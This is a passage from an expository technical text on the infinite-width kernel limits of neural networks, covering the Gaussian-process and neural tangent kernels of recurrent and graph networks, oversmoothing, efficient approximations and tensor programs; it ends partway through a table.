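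Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti derived the limit for fully connected networks in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020), and Bracale, Fortini and colleagues extended it to convolutional networks in *Infinite-channel deep convolutional Stable neural networks* (2021). The outputs tend to a stable process, whose values at any finite set of inputs and pixels have a joint stable distribution. Covariances do not exist, so the recursion from layer to layer uses the spectral measure, which describes the directions of the joint space in which large values occur. The activation function must grow more slowly than linearly, because the proof needs $\mathbb E|\sigma(u)|^\alpha$ to be finite and a stable variable with index $\alpha<2$ has no finite moment of order $\alpha$. This excludes ReLU. Bracale and colleagues left a corresponding NTK as future work.

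A kernel still describes the limit, but in a weaker sense. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) shows that the limit for fully connected networks is Gaussian given certain random scales drawn at each layer. The kernel therefore stays random at infinite width, and Bayesian inference can update it using the training data, which is impossible when the kernel is fixed.

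Few practitioners initialise networks with heavy-tailed weights, as *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) acknowledges. The paper also proves that the weights need only have stable-like tails for the limit to hold. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) cites work reporting that gradient descent can produce heavy-tailed weights, but this happens during training, and the Gaussian limit still applies to those networks at initialisation.

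## How does a recurrent network become a kernel?

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a hidden state, a vector of $n$ units that it updates from the new input and the previous state. Unrolled in time, it is a deep network with one layer per step. Each layer receives its own input, but all layers share the same weights, whereas a convolutional network reuses its filters across positions and has new ones in every layer. In the infinite-width limit, $n$ grows while the number of steps stays fixed.

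### A covariance for every pair of time steps

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ be a sequence of vectors. A simple recurrent network computes

$$z_t(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{w}{n}}\,W\sigma\big(z_{t-1}(x)\big)+\sqrt u\,Ux_t+\sqrt b\,B,\qquad f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,V\cdot\sigma\big(z_T(x)\big).$$

The recurrent matrix $W$, the input matrix $U$, the bias $B$ and the readout $V$ have independent standard Gaussian entries. The constants $w$, $u$ and $b$ set their variances, and $w$ replaces the earlier constant $c$. The state starts at zero, so the first step has no recurrent term.

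The earlier derivations held the layers below fixed and treated the next weights as still random. That fails here because $W$ has already shaped the state that would be held fixed. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, proved that the limit is Gaussian anyway, by writing the network as a list of simple operations. The covariance is also the one that the naive argument would give. For a second sequence $x'$ of length $T'$, which may differ from $T$,

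$$\Sigma_{t,t'}(x,x')=w\,K_{t-1,t'-1}(x,x')+u\,x_t\cdot x'_{t'}+b,\qquad K_{t,t'}(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(p)\sigma(q)\big].$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_{t,t'}(x,x')$ and variances $\Sigma_{t,t}(x,x)$ and $\Sigma_{t',t'}(x',x')$. $K$ is zero if either index is zero. The NNGP kernel of the network is $K_{T,T'}(x,x')$.

The recursion lowers both time indices by one, much as a convolutional filter moves both pixels together. The kernel therefore compares the last input of one sequence with the last input of the other, the next-to-last with the next-to-last, and so on. This aligns sequences of different lengths at their ends, without padding. If recurrent layers are stacked, each layer above the first replaces $u\,x_t\cdot x'_{t'}$ with $u\,K_{t,t'}$ from the layer below.

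Yang compared this limit with the outputs of randomly initialised networks with 1,000 units. The networks read two similar sentences, of seven and nine words, and gave an output after each word. Across 100 random networks, the covariances of the 16 outputs typically varied by no more than a tenth of their limiting values. The kernel also reflects context. It gave a high similarity to the outputs after "lazy" in one sentence and "dog" in the other because the sentences are nearly the same up to those points, even though the two words have dissimilar vectors.

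Reservoir computing is a practical method that uses such networks, keeping the recurrent weights random and training only the readout. At infinite width, this is exactly Gaussian process inference with the kernel above.

### The recurrent tangent kernel

Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the NTK. Let $\delta_t(x)$ be $\sqrt n$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $z_t(x)$. Since $W$ acts at every step, its gradient is a sum over steps, and the inner product of two such gradients is a double sum:

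$$\big\langle\nabla_W f(x),\nabla_W f(x')\big\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T'}\Big[\tfrac1n\,\delta_t(x)\cdot\delta_{t'}(x')\Big]\Big[\tfrac wn\,\sigma\big(z_{t-1}(x)\big)\cdot\sigma\big(z_{t'-1}(x')\big)\Big].$$

The second bracket tends to $wK_{t-1,t'-1}$. The gradients for $U$ and $B$ give the same expression with $u\,x_t\cdot x'_{t'}$ and $b$ in that bracket, so the three together contribute $\Sigma_{t,t'}$. Call the limit of the first bracket $\Pi_{t,t'}$. It follows a recursion that runs backwards from the output:

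$$\Pi_{T,T'}=\dot K_{T,T'},\qquad \Pi_{t,t'}=w\,\dot K_{t,t'}\,\Pi_{t+1,t'+1},$$

with $\dot K$ defined as for convolutional networks.

Suppose that $t$ and $t'$ are not equally far from the ends of their sequences. The recursion then reaches the last step of one sequence while it is still inside the other. The gradient at a last step is proportional to the readout weights $V$, whereas the gradient at an earlier step has also passed through the transpose of $W$. In the limit the two are uncorrelated, so $\Pi_{t,t'}=0$. The double sum collapses to a single sum over the number of steps $s$ back from the end:

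$$\Theta(x,x')=K_{T,T'}+\sum_{s=0}^{\min(T,T')-1}\Pi_{T-s,T'-s}\,\Sigma_{T-s,T'-s}.$$

The first term comes from training the readout. We can also compute the sum recursively from the start of the sequences, using $\Psi_{t,t'}=\Sigma_{t,t'}+w\,\dot K_{t-1,t'-1}\Psi_{t-1,t'-1}$ and $\Theta=K_{T,T'}+\dot K_{T,T'}\Psi_{T,T'}$. This is the recursion for a fully connected network, except that a new input enters at every layer.

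Alemohammad and colleagues also proved that the kernel matrix of the training set changes by only order $1/\sqrt n$ during gradient flow if the limiting matrix is positive definite.

### When weight sharing is visible

If both sequences have length $T$, this network has the same NNGP kernel as one with new, independent weights at every step. In that case, the kernel depends only on the covariances $\Sigma_{t,t}$, which follow the same recursion in both networks.

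The NTKs are equal too, for a slightly different reason. If each step has its own weights, the gradient has no cross terms between steps. Sharing weights introduces cross terms, but they vanish in the infinite-width limit because $\Pi_{t,t'}=0$ for $t\ne t'$. Alemohammad and colleagues' theorem covers only inputs of the same length, although their introduction says without qualification that sharing weights does not change the form of the kernel.

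When the lengths differ, the last states of the two sequences come from different steps. A network with new weights at each step then has $\Sigma_{T,T'}=0$, while the recurrent network generally does not. This difference depends partly on how the new weights are numbered. Numbering them backwards from the end of each sequence lines them up as in the recurrent kernel, and the two kernels are again equal for all lengths.

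No renumbering helps when the outputs are averaged over time with one shared readout. The NNGP kernel is then

$$\frac{1}{TT'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T'}K_{t,t'}(x,x'),$$

which uses every cross-time covariance, just as global average pooling uses every pair of pixels. Alemohammad, Balestriero and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernels for Non-Time-Series Data*, avoided this double sum by giving each step its own readout weights. Only the terms with $t=t'$ survive, and both the NNGP kernel and the NTK become plain sums over steps. They call this average pooling, but in the terms used for images it is a flattened readout, and it requires sequences of equal length. The shared readout would have required them to store $T^2$ numbers for every pair of training examples. They also treated bidirectional networks, which add the output of a second, independent network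 that reads the sequence in reverse. The kernels of the two networks simply add.

Suppose a linear network has $w=0.5$, $u=1$ and no bias, and receives two sequences with a single pulse each, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. If the output is read at the last step, the NNGP kernel between the sequences is zero because their pulses are at different distances from the end. Averaging the output over time with a shared readout raises the kernel to $1.5/9\approx0.167$, and the kernel of the first sequence with itself is $1.75/9\approx0.194$. Regression trained only on the first sequence, with target 1, then predicts 0.86 for the second. If the network had new weights at every step, the prediction would be 0 even with the averaged readout.

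### One calculation for deep and recurrent networks

In *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021) derived the NNGP kernels of deep and recurrent networks in one calculation, using methods from the physics of disordered systems. They wrote the distribution of the outputs as an integral over all the pre-activations and averaged it over the weights. This leaves terms that couple pairs of steps (or layers) $a$ and $b$, each multiplied by a factor $M_{a,b}$. The calculation differs between the two architectures only in this factor, which is 1 for every pair in a recurrent network but only for $a=b$ in a deep network, where it is otherwise 0.

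The integrand depends on the units only through averages such as $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma(z_{a,i})\sigma(z_{b,i})$. Its exponent is proportional to $n$, so as $n$ grows the integral concentrates on a single value of these averages, which solves the covariance recursion.

The two architectures agree even when the output is read at every step, provided that the activation function is odd, as $\tanh$ is, the only input arrives at the first step, and no bias is shared across steps. In this case, if the states at two different steps are uncorrelated, the expected product $\mathbb E[\sigma(p)\sigma(q)]$ factors into $\mathbb E[\sigma(p)]\,\mathbb E[\sigma(q)]=0$, so the states one step later are also uncorrelated. By induction, all the cross-time covariances vanish, though they remain for ReLU because it is not odd.

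The equality holds only at infinite width. Segadlo and colleagues compared the outputs of randomly initialised ReLU networks with the Gaussian limit. Beyond about 15 steps, the recurrent networks were further from the limit than deep networks of the same width. They expected this, since a recurrent network has $n^2$ independent recurrent weights, while a deep network with $T$ layers has about $Tn^2$. Alemohammad and colleagues found similar rates of convergence with and without weight sharing, but they measured the empirical NTK on sequences of only five steps. The method of Segadlo and colleagues also gives the corrections of order $1/n$, which are larger in recurrent networks because fluctuations at different times reinforce each other. Helias and colleagues follow the same derivation in their 2026 lecture notes.

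### How the initial variances set the memory

The kernel's memory is easiest to see in a linear network, where $K_{t,t'}=\Sigma_{t,t'}$. With $u=1$ and no bias, unrolling the recursion gives

$$K_{T,T'}(x,x')=\sum_{k\ge0}w^k\,x_{T-k}\cdot x'_{T'-k},$$

where the sum stops at the start of the shorter sequence. With $w=0.5$, each step back counts half as much as the one after it. For the NTK, $\dot K=1$ and $\Pi_{T-s,T'-s}=w^s$. An input $k$ steps back then appears in $k+1$ terms of the sum, each with weight $w^k$, and once more in the readout term, so its total weight is $(k+2)w^k$.

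| Steps back | NNGP weight | NTK weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0117 |

The NTK has a longer memory than the NNGP kernel. In a long sequence, the average distance back, weighted by these numbers, is 1.67 steps for the NTK and 1 step for the NNGP kernel.

In *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021) proved that training a wide linear recurrent network is equivalent to training a one-dimensional convolution with a separate coefficient for each time lag. Each coefficient has a fixed scale, and the square of that scale is its NTK weight. After a given number of gradient steps, a coefficient has changed by an amount at most proportional to its NTK weight, so the network is slow to learn dependence on the distant past. Their NTK weights for $w=0.5$ are 2, 2,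 1.5, 1 and so on, because they put the variance in the trainable weights instead of in a multiplier. This has the same effect as doubling the learning rate of the recurrent matrix.

Emami and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards short memory, which is right for distant inputs but not always for recent ones. With $w=0.9$, the weight $(k+2)w^k$ on the input $k$ steps back rises at first, peaks seven and eight steps back at more than twice the weight of the final input, and then decays. The NNGP weights halve about every 6.6 steps at $w=0.9$ and every 69 steps at $w=0.99$. At $w=1$ the NNGP kernel weights all steps equally, and above 1 the earliest inputs dominate and the kernel grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Emami and colleagues require $w<1$ so that bounded inputs give bounded outputs.

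With ReLU the boundary moves to $w=2$, because ReLU removes half of the signal's mean square at each step. Segadlo and colleagues found that a small change in the variance of the first state is multiplied by $w/2$ at every later step. Alemohammad and colleagues measured memory in the NTK by differentiating the kernel with respect to the input at each step of random sequences 100 steps long. For ReLU the sensitivity was nearly constant over time at $w=2$. A slightly smaller $w$ concentrated the sensitivity on the last steps, and a slightly larger $w$ concentrated it on the first. When they tuned the kernel for classification, they searched only values of $w$ between about 1.80 and 2.16. With the error function, a sigmoid-shaped activation, any change in $w$ from their baseline of 1 shifted the sensitivity towards the last steps.

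If each sequence starts from its own random initial state, that state adds to the sequence's variance but not to its covariance with other sequences. It acts as noise at the start, and Alemohammad and colleagues found that it makes the first steps less important.

### Gates

Many practical recurrent networks use gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step to control how much of the old state it keeps. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new state is $(1-g_t)$ times the old state plus $g_t$ times a candidate $\sigma(a_t)$, entry by entry. Both $g_t$ and $a_t$ depend on the input and the previous state, through separate weight matrices. Starting from zero, the state after $t$ steps is

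$$s_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\sigma(a_j)\,g_j\prod_{l=j+1}^{t}(1-g_l).$$

The expected product of two such states is no longer an expectation over two Gaussian variables. Yang derived it for the GRU. With primes for the second sequence, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t'}\mathbb E\big[\sigma(a_i)\sigma(a'_j)\big]\;\mathbb E\Big[g_i\prod_{p=i+1}^{t}(1-g_p)\;g'_j\prod_{q=j+1}^{t'}(1-g'_q)\Big].$$

The candidates can be averaged separately from the gates because their weight matrices are independent. The gates at different steps share a matrix, so the second expectation can involve the gates of every step in both sequences, and the dimension of the integral grows with the length of the sequences. A GRU also has a reset gate, which multiplies the old state before it enters the candidate. This adds only one more expectation, of a product of two gates.

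Yang calls the large integral hopeless for general activation functions. It becomes manageable if the error function replaces $\tanh$ and a rescaled error function replaces the usual sigmoid gate. The expectation then equals the probability that every entry of a certain Gaussian vector is positive, for which efficient numerical methods exist. Yang omits the similar program for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design. Alemohammad and colleagues left the NTKs of gated networks to future work.

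## How does a graph neural network become a kernel?

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For example, the nodes can be papers joined by citations, or atoms joined by bonds. Each node has a vector of features, such as the words that a paper contains. Most graph neural networks work by message passing, which repeatedly updates every node (Jegelka, 2022, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*). Each layer aggregates the features of a node's neighbours, for instance by averaging them, and then applies a nonlinearity and weights that are the same for all nodes. After $L$ layers, a node's representation depends on everything within $L$ steps of it. In the infinite-width limit, the number of units at each node goes to infinity while the graph stays fixed.

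The kernel compares two nodes in node prediction and two graphs in graph prediction. In node prediction, some nodes of a single graph have labels, and the network predicts the labels of the others, such as the topics of papers. In graph prediction, each training example is a whole graph with one label, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

### A covariance for every pair of nodes

Let the graph have $N$ nodes, and let the rows of $X$ hold their features. The aggregation matrix $A$ has an entry $A_{uv}$ for the weight of node $v$ in the aggregate at node $u$. This entry is zero unless $v$ is $u$ itself or one of its neighbours. For a plain sum the other entries are 1, and for row-averaging they are 1 divided by the number of neighbours plus one. The widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) divides by the square root of the product of these counts for $u$ and $v$, which makes $A$ symmetric.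 The pre-activation of unit $i$ at node $u$ is

$$z^{(1)}_i(u)=\sum_{v}A_{uv}\sum_k W^{(1)}_{ik}x_k(v),\qquad z^{(h+1)}_i(u)=\sqrt{\tfrac cn}\sum_{v}A_{uv}\sum_{j=1}^{n}W^{(h+1)}_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(v)\big).$$

As in the convolutional derivation, only products of a weight with itself survive the average over the weights. With the layers below fixed, the covariance between nodes $u$ and $u'$ is therefore

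$$\sum_{v,v'}A_{uv}A_{u'v'}\left[\frac cn\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(v)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(v')\big)\right].$$

The bracket tends to its expectation as $n$ grows. In matrix form, with $z$ a vector that has one entry per node, each layer does the following to the covariances:

$$K^{(h)}=c\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)\sigma(z)^\top\big],\quad z\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\Sigma^{(h-1)}\big),\qquad\qquad \Sigma^{(h)}=A\,K^{(h)}A^\top .$$

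The recursion starts from $K^{(0)}=XX^\top$, and a network with $h+1$ graph layers has the NNGP kernel $\Sigma^{(h)}$. *Graph Neural Network-Inspired Kernels for Gaussian Processes in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Niu, Anitescu and Chen, 2023) proves this limit for ReLU, with the widths going to infinity one layer at a time.

The neighbours of a node in a graph network have no natural order and share one weight matrix, so every pair of neighbours contributes to the average, whereas in a convolutional network only pairs of pixels at the same offset within their patches contribute. Even the variance at a single node depends on covariances between different nodes one layer down. Weight sharing therefore affects the kernel even without pooling. If the network used separate, independent weights for each node it updates, different nodes would have zero covariance at infinite width, and regression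 would predict zero at every unlabelled node.

Because of this mixing, every layer needs the full $N\times N$ matrix, even if only a few nodes have labels, and a change to the graph means recomputing the kernel from scratch.

The tangent kernel follows the same pattern. Cobanoglu (2023), in *Infinite Width Graph Neural Networks for Node Regression/ Classification*, derived it for an arbitrary matrix $A$:

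$$\Theta^{(0)}=\Sigma^{(0)},\qquad \Theta^{(h)}=A\left[K^{(h)}+\dot K^{(h)}\odot\Theta^{(h-1)}\right]A^\top ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\dot K^{(h)}$ has $\sigma'$ in place of $\sigma$. If $A$ is the identity, no information passes between nodes, and the formula reduces to the fully connected NTK. This makes a useful check. The formula that Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2022), in *Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks*, give as a sum over layers passes it, but Cobanoglu noticed that an earlier version gave zero for any two different nodes.

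Niu and colleagues also turned their proof into a recipe that translates a network step by step:

| Step in the network | Effect on the covariance matrix $K$ |
|---|---|
| Aggregate over neighbours | $K$ becomes $AKA^\top$ |
| Multiply by random weights | $K$ scales by the weight variance times the width |
| Add a bias | Every entry grows by the bias variance |
| Apply the activation function | $K$ becomes $\mathbb E[\sigma(z)\sigma(z)^\top]$ with $z\sim\mathcal N(0,K)$ |
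| Add an independent branch | The two covariance matrices add |

The recipe assumes $A$ is fixed, but in graph attention networks the aggregation weights depend on the features. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) derives a Gaussian limit for these networks in which the number of attention heads (parallel sets of such weights) grows along with the width.

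Regression without noise can fit arbitrary labels only if the kernel matrix is positive definite. According to a theorem of Niu and colleagues, the matrix is positive definite for ReLU networks with at least three layers on a connected graph, provided that $A$ has no negative entries and no two rows of the input covariance are proportional. $A$ must also be invertible, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. It is not invertible when two linked nodes have the same other neighbours, because their rows in $A$ are identical under all three rules above. The network then gives both nodes the same output whatever their features, so the kernel cannot separate them.

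### Three nodes in a path

Take a path of three nodes, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The network is linear ($\sigma(z)=z$, $c=1$), averages over each node and its neighbours, and starts from uncorrelated features of equal size, so that $XX^\top$ is the identity. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ 0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{(0)}=AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac13&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac13&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

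The two end nodes have no edge between them, but both include the middle node in their averages. After one layer their covariance is $1/4$ and their variances are $1/2$, so their correlation is 0.5. A second layer multiplies the covariance matrix by $A$ and $A^\top$ again and raises the correlation to $45/54\approx0.83$.

| Layers | Correlation of the two ends | Correlation of an end with the middle | Learning speed, sum to difference |
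|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 44 |

The last column is for the case where only the two ends have labels. In a linear network with $L$ layers, the NTK is $L$ times the NNGP kernel, so both kernels give the two ends the same correlation $\rho$. Gradient descent then fits the sum of the two labels $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as fast as their difference. With three layers this ratio is 44, so the network learns what the ends have in common long before it learns how they differ.

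This is oversmoothing, the loss of distinctions between nodes as a graph network gets deeper. In the example, each layer halves the difference between the outputs at the two ends, while the part they share settles at a non-zero level. Nonlinearity can add to the effect. With ReLU, the correlation after two layers is 0.87 instead of 0.83, because the ReLU expectation also makes inputs more similar, as it does in fully connected networks.

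Niu and colleagues proved a general version for ReLU networks without biases, on connected graphs with self-loops and a symmetric $A$. The smallest correlation between any two nodes rises with depth and tends to 1. If the weight variance is large enough, the suitably rescaled covariance matrix tends to $vv^\top$, where $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $A$. For a GCN, the entries of $v$ depend only on how many neighbours each node has, so the limit does not depend on the features.

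Skip connections can slow or stop this collapse. One design, GCNII, mixes a fraction $\alpha$ of the initial features into every layer. Its kernel treats the propagated features and the initial features as independent, so it replaces $AKA^\top$ with $(1-\alpha)^2AKA^\top+\alpha^2K^{(0)}$, up to a constant factor. This adds the initial covariance $K^{(0)}$ back at every layer.

### Comparing whole graphs

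Du, Hou and colleagues (2019) derived the NTK for graph prediction in *Graph Neural Tangent Kernel*. Suppose a graph $G$ has $N$ nodes, features $X$ and aggregation matrix $A$, and a graph $G'$ has the corresponding $N'$, $X'$ and $A'$. The calculation keeps two $N\times N'$ matrices, each with an entry for each pairing of a node in $G$ with a node in $G'$. $C$ holds the covariances of the current node features, and $\Theta$ holds the tangent kernels. Both start as $XX'^\top$.

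The network consists of $L$ blocks, each with one aggregation and then $R$ fully connected layers. An aggregation changes the matrices to

$$C\leftarrow A\,C\,A'^\top,\qquad \Theta\leftarrow A\,\Theta\,A'^\top .$$

For a fully connected layer, compute $K$ and $\dot K$ from $C$ as before, one pair of nodes at a time. The variances that this requires come from running the same calculation on $G$ with itself and on $G'$ with itself. The updates are

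$$\Theta\leftarrow K+\dot K\odot\Theta,\qquad C\leftarrow K .$$

After the last block, the network adds up the features of all nodes and applies the output weights. The kernel is accordingly a sum over all pairs of nodes:

$$\Theta(G,G')=\sum_{u\in G}\sum_{u'\in G'}\Theta_{uu'} .$$

Global average pooling gives the same kind of sum for images. A flattened readout would make no sense for graphs because the nodes of two graphs do not correspond. The sum over pairs does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. It also grows with the size of the graphs. Duplicating $G$, with no edges between the copies, doubles its kernel with every other graph.

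Du and colleagues also covered jumping knowledge, a kind of skip connection in which the readout uses the node features from every block, not only the last. Each block has its own output weights, so products between different blocks average to zero. The kernel is therefore the sum of the readouts after each block, plus a readout of the input features.

For the simplest version of this kernel, with one block and one fully connected layer, Du and colleagues proved that it can learn certain functions from a reasonable number of examples. They scaled every node's aggregated feature vector $\bar h_u$ to length 1 and considered labels of the form

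$$y=\alpha_1\sum_u\bar h_u^\top\beta_1+\sum_{l\ge1}\alpha_{2l}\sum_u\big(\bar h_u^\top\beta_{2l}\big)^{2l}.$$

The labels are sums over nodes of a linear term and even powers. The proof expands the kernel as a power series and matches it with the labels term by term. If the coefficients are not too large, the bound on the expected test loss scales as $V/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training graphs and $V$ is the largest number of nodes in any of them. Doubling $V$ therefore requires four times as many training graphs for the same guarantee.

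### Cheaper kernels

Computing an aggregation directly requires a double sum over neighbours for each of the $NN'$ pairs of nodes. For dense graphs with $N$ nodes each, this takes about $N^4$ steps for a pair of graphs and $m^2N^4$ for $m$ graphs. Jiang, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Graph Neural Tangent Kernel via Kronecker Sketching*, pointed out that two ordinary matrix products give the same result in about $m^2N^3$ steps. They reduced the computation further by sketching, which compresses the matrices with random projections before multiplying them, and proved that under certain assumptions the simplest kernel keeps a similar learning guarantee.

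The number of pairs matters more when the graphs are small. The 1,000 social networks in the IMDB-BINARY dataset have about 20 nodes each, but they form roughly 500,000 pairs. Even so, Du and colleagues reported in 2019 that their kernel took 2 minutes on this dataset, while training a comparable graph network took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The main difficulty in node prediction is the size of the $N\times N$ kernel matrix. For PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, it has 389 million entries per layer. Niu and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by choosing a small set of $N_a$ landmark nodes and writing $K\approx QQ^\top$, where $Q$ has $N$ rows but only about $N_a$ columns. Aggregation turns $Q$ into $AQ$. For the activation function, they compute the expectation only for pairs of nodes that include a landmark, and set the new $Q$ to $K_{:a}K_{aa}^{-1/2}$, where $K_{:a}$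 holds the landmark columns and $K_{aa}$ the entries between landmarks. This applies the Nyström approximation at every layer. With $M$ edges, a layer takes on the order of $MN_a+NN_a^2+N_a^3$ steps, which is linear in the size of the graph if the number of landmarks stays fixed.

In the 2023 experiments, the exact kernel ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, but the low-rank kernel did not. Where both could run, using the low-rank kernel had a modest effect on test performance. Its classification score was 79.8% on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, compared with 82.8% for the exact kernel, and 78.1% on PubMed, compared with 79.6%. It did slightly better than the exact kernel on three regression tasks.

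Another option is to simplify the graph. Cobanoglu removed 90% of the edges before computing the computationally intensive attention kernels. The method uses effective resistance, which treats the graph as an electrical network and favours keeping edges with few alternative routes around them. For a fixed $A$, having fewer edges reduces the computation needed for aggregation, but the matrix of node pairs stays the same size.

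Wang and Huang (2025), in *Simplifying Graph Kernels for Efficient*, changed the network instead. Their kernels carry out all the aggregation steps first and then apply the nonlinear part once. The simplified graph neural tangent kernel (SGTK) applies a single NTK update to the aggregated covariances. The simplified graph neural kernel (SGNK) is an NNGP kernel with the error function as activation, so it has a closed form. If $\tilde x_u$ is the aggregated feature vector of node $u$ with a 1 appended, then

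$$\Theta_{uv}=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2\,\tilde x_u^\top\tilde x_v}{\sqrt{(1+2\,\tilde x_u^\top\tilde x_u)(1+2\,\tilde x_v^\top\tilde x_v)}} .$$

These are exact kernels for a different network, one without nonlinearities between aggregations. In the three-node path, two aggregations in a row give the end nodes a correlation of 0.83 before the nonlinear step, compared with 0.87 when there is a ReLU between the aggregations.

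On IMDB-BINARY with five aggregation steps, Wang and Huang measured 4,176 seconds for the graph NTK, 162 for SGTK and 62 for SGNK. The simplification probably accounts for only part of the speed-up, because with one aggregation step the graph NTK and SGTK should do almost the same work, yet they took 1,455 and 161 seconds. Du and colleagues reported 2 minutes for the graph NTK on the same dataset, though on different hardware, which also suggests that the implementation matters a great deal.

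### Kernels on growing graphs

The kernel for a very large graph would be easier to compute if a smaller graph of the same kind had nearly the same kernel. Krishnagopal and Ruiz (2023), in *Graph Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved a result of this type using graphons. A graphon is a symmetric function $w(s,t)$ on the unit square with values between 0 and 1. In a graph drawn from it, each node has a random position between 0 and 1, and nodes at positions $s$ and $t$ are linked with probability $w(s,t)$. If $w$ is constant, all links are equally likely; if it is larger in blocks along the diagonal, the graph has communities. A sequence of graphs converges to a graphon when the density of every small pattern, such as a triangle, approaches the density implied by the graphon.

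In their setting, the inputs are different signals on one graph, such as the initial opinions of everyone in a social network, and the network outputs a value at every node. The tangent kernel between two signals is thus an $N\times N$ matrix. Krishnagopal and Ruiz divide the adjacency matrix by $N$, so that as the graph grows, aggregation tends to an integral:

$$\frac1N\sum_{v}a_{uv}\,x(v)\;\longrightarrow\;\int_0^1 w(s,t)\,x(t)\,dt ,$$

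where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the position of $u$. Replacing every aggregation in the network with this integral gives a graphon neural network, which has its own tangent kernel. If the graphs and signals converge, the graph NTK converges to the graphon NTK as an operator on signals. When the graphon and the signals vary smoothly, Krishnagopal and Ruiz bound the error by a constant over $N$ for suitably sampled graphs. The eigenvalues converge too. Since these set the speed of learning in the kernel regime, a moderate graph can indicate how fast a wide network would train on a large one.

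The theorem holds the weights fixed while the graph grows, so it concerns the empirical NTK at finite width. It also applies only to dense graphs, in which the number of edges grows as $N^2$. If each node keeps a bounded number of neighbours, as in a molecule, the edge density goes to zero and so does the graphon.

Krishnagopal and Ruiz tested the transfer by fitting kernel regression on a small graph and comparing its test error there with its test error on a larger one. In a movie recommendation task where the larger graph had 1,000 movies, the errors differed by 6.8% when the small graph had 100 movies and by 0.09% when it had 300. In simulations of opinion dynamics on random graphs with communities, the gap was still about 40% when going from 100 nodes to 300. The gap also narrowed with size on three citation networks, although these are sparse and the theorem does not cover them. On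 two of the three, the largest eigenvalue from a 1,600-node sample was within about 30% of the value for the larger graph.

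## How do tensor programs prove these limits all at once?

The convolutional, recurrent and graph kernels all come from nearly the same calculation, but at first every new architecture needed its own proof that the calculation was right. Tensor programs replaced these proofs with one theorem. A tensor program is a network's computation written as a list of matrix multiplications and coordinatewise functions, which act on each entry of a vector separately. Once a network is in this form, a few fixed rules give its infinite-width limit line by line.

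Yang introduced the method in 2019 in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, then extended it and made it easier to follow in the *Tensor Programs* series of papers.

### Why the layer-by-layer argument breaks down

The basic derivation assumes that each weight matrix is independent of the vector it multiplies, which fails in a recurrent network from the third step on. The state at step 2 depends on $W\sigma(z_1)$, so holding that state fixed also fixes this product. Under that constraint, the entries of $W$ are no longer independent Gaussians when the network applies $W$ again at step 3.

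The backward pass causes the same problem in every network, even a fully connected one that reuses no weights. Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output towards the input, multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix used in the forward pass. $W^\top$ has the same entries as $W$, and $W$ has already affected the activations that the gradient depends on. Jacot and colleagues avoided the problem by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time. This does not work for a recurrent network, because all its steps share one matrix and therefore one width.

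### A recurrent network as a program

In *Tensor Programs I*, Yang defined a small language called Netsor, with three types of variable. A-variables are random matrices with independent Gaussian entries. G-variables are vectors whose entries become Gaussian as the width grows. H-variables are coordinatewise functions of G-variables and need not be Gaussian.

Three rules create new variables. MatMul multiplies a vector by a matrix and gives a G-variable. LinComb adds G-variables with fixed coefficients and gives another G-variable. Nonlin applies a function to one or more G-variables, coordinate by coordinate, and gives an H-variable.

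We can write the simple recurrent network from earlier, with two steps, as a tensor program. To keep the program's lines short, we let $W$ absorb its scale factor, so its entries have variance $w/n$. We write $p_t=\sqrt u\,Ux_t$ for the input's contribution and $q=\sqrt b\,B$ for the bias. The program's inputs are the matrix $W$ and the G-variables $p_1$, $p_2$, $q$ and $V$.

| Line | Rule | Type of result |
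|---|---|---|
| $z_1:=p_1+q$ | LinComb | G |
| $s_1:=\sigma(z_1)$ | Nonlin | H |
| $a:=Ws_1$ | MatMul | G |
| $z_2:=a+p_2+q$ | LinComb | G |
| $s_2:=\sigma(z_2)$ | Nonlin | H |

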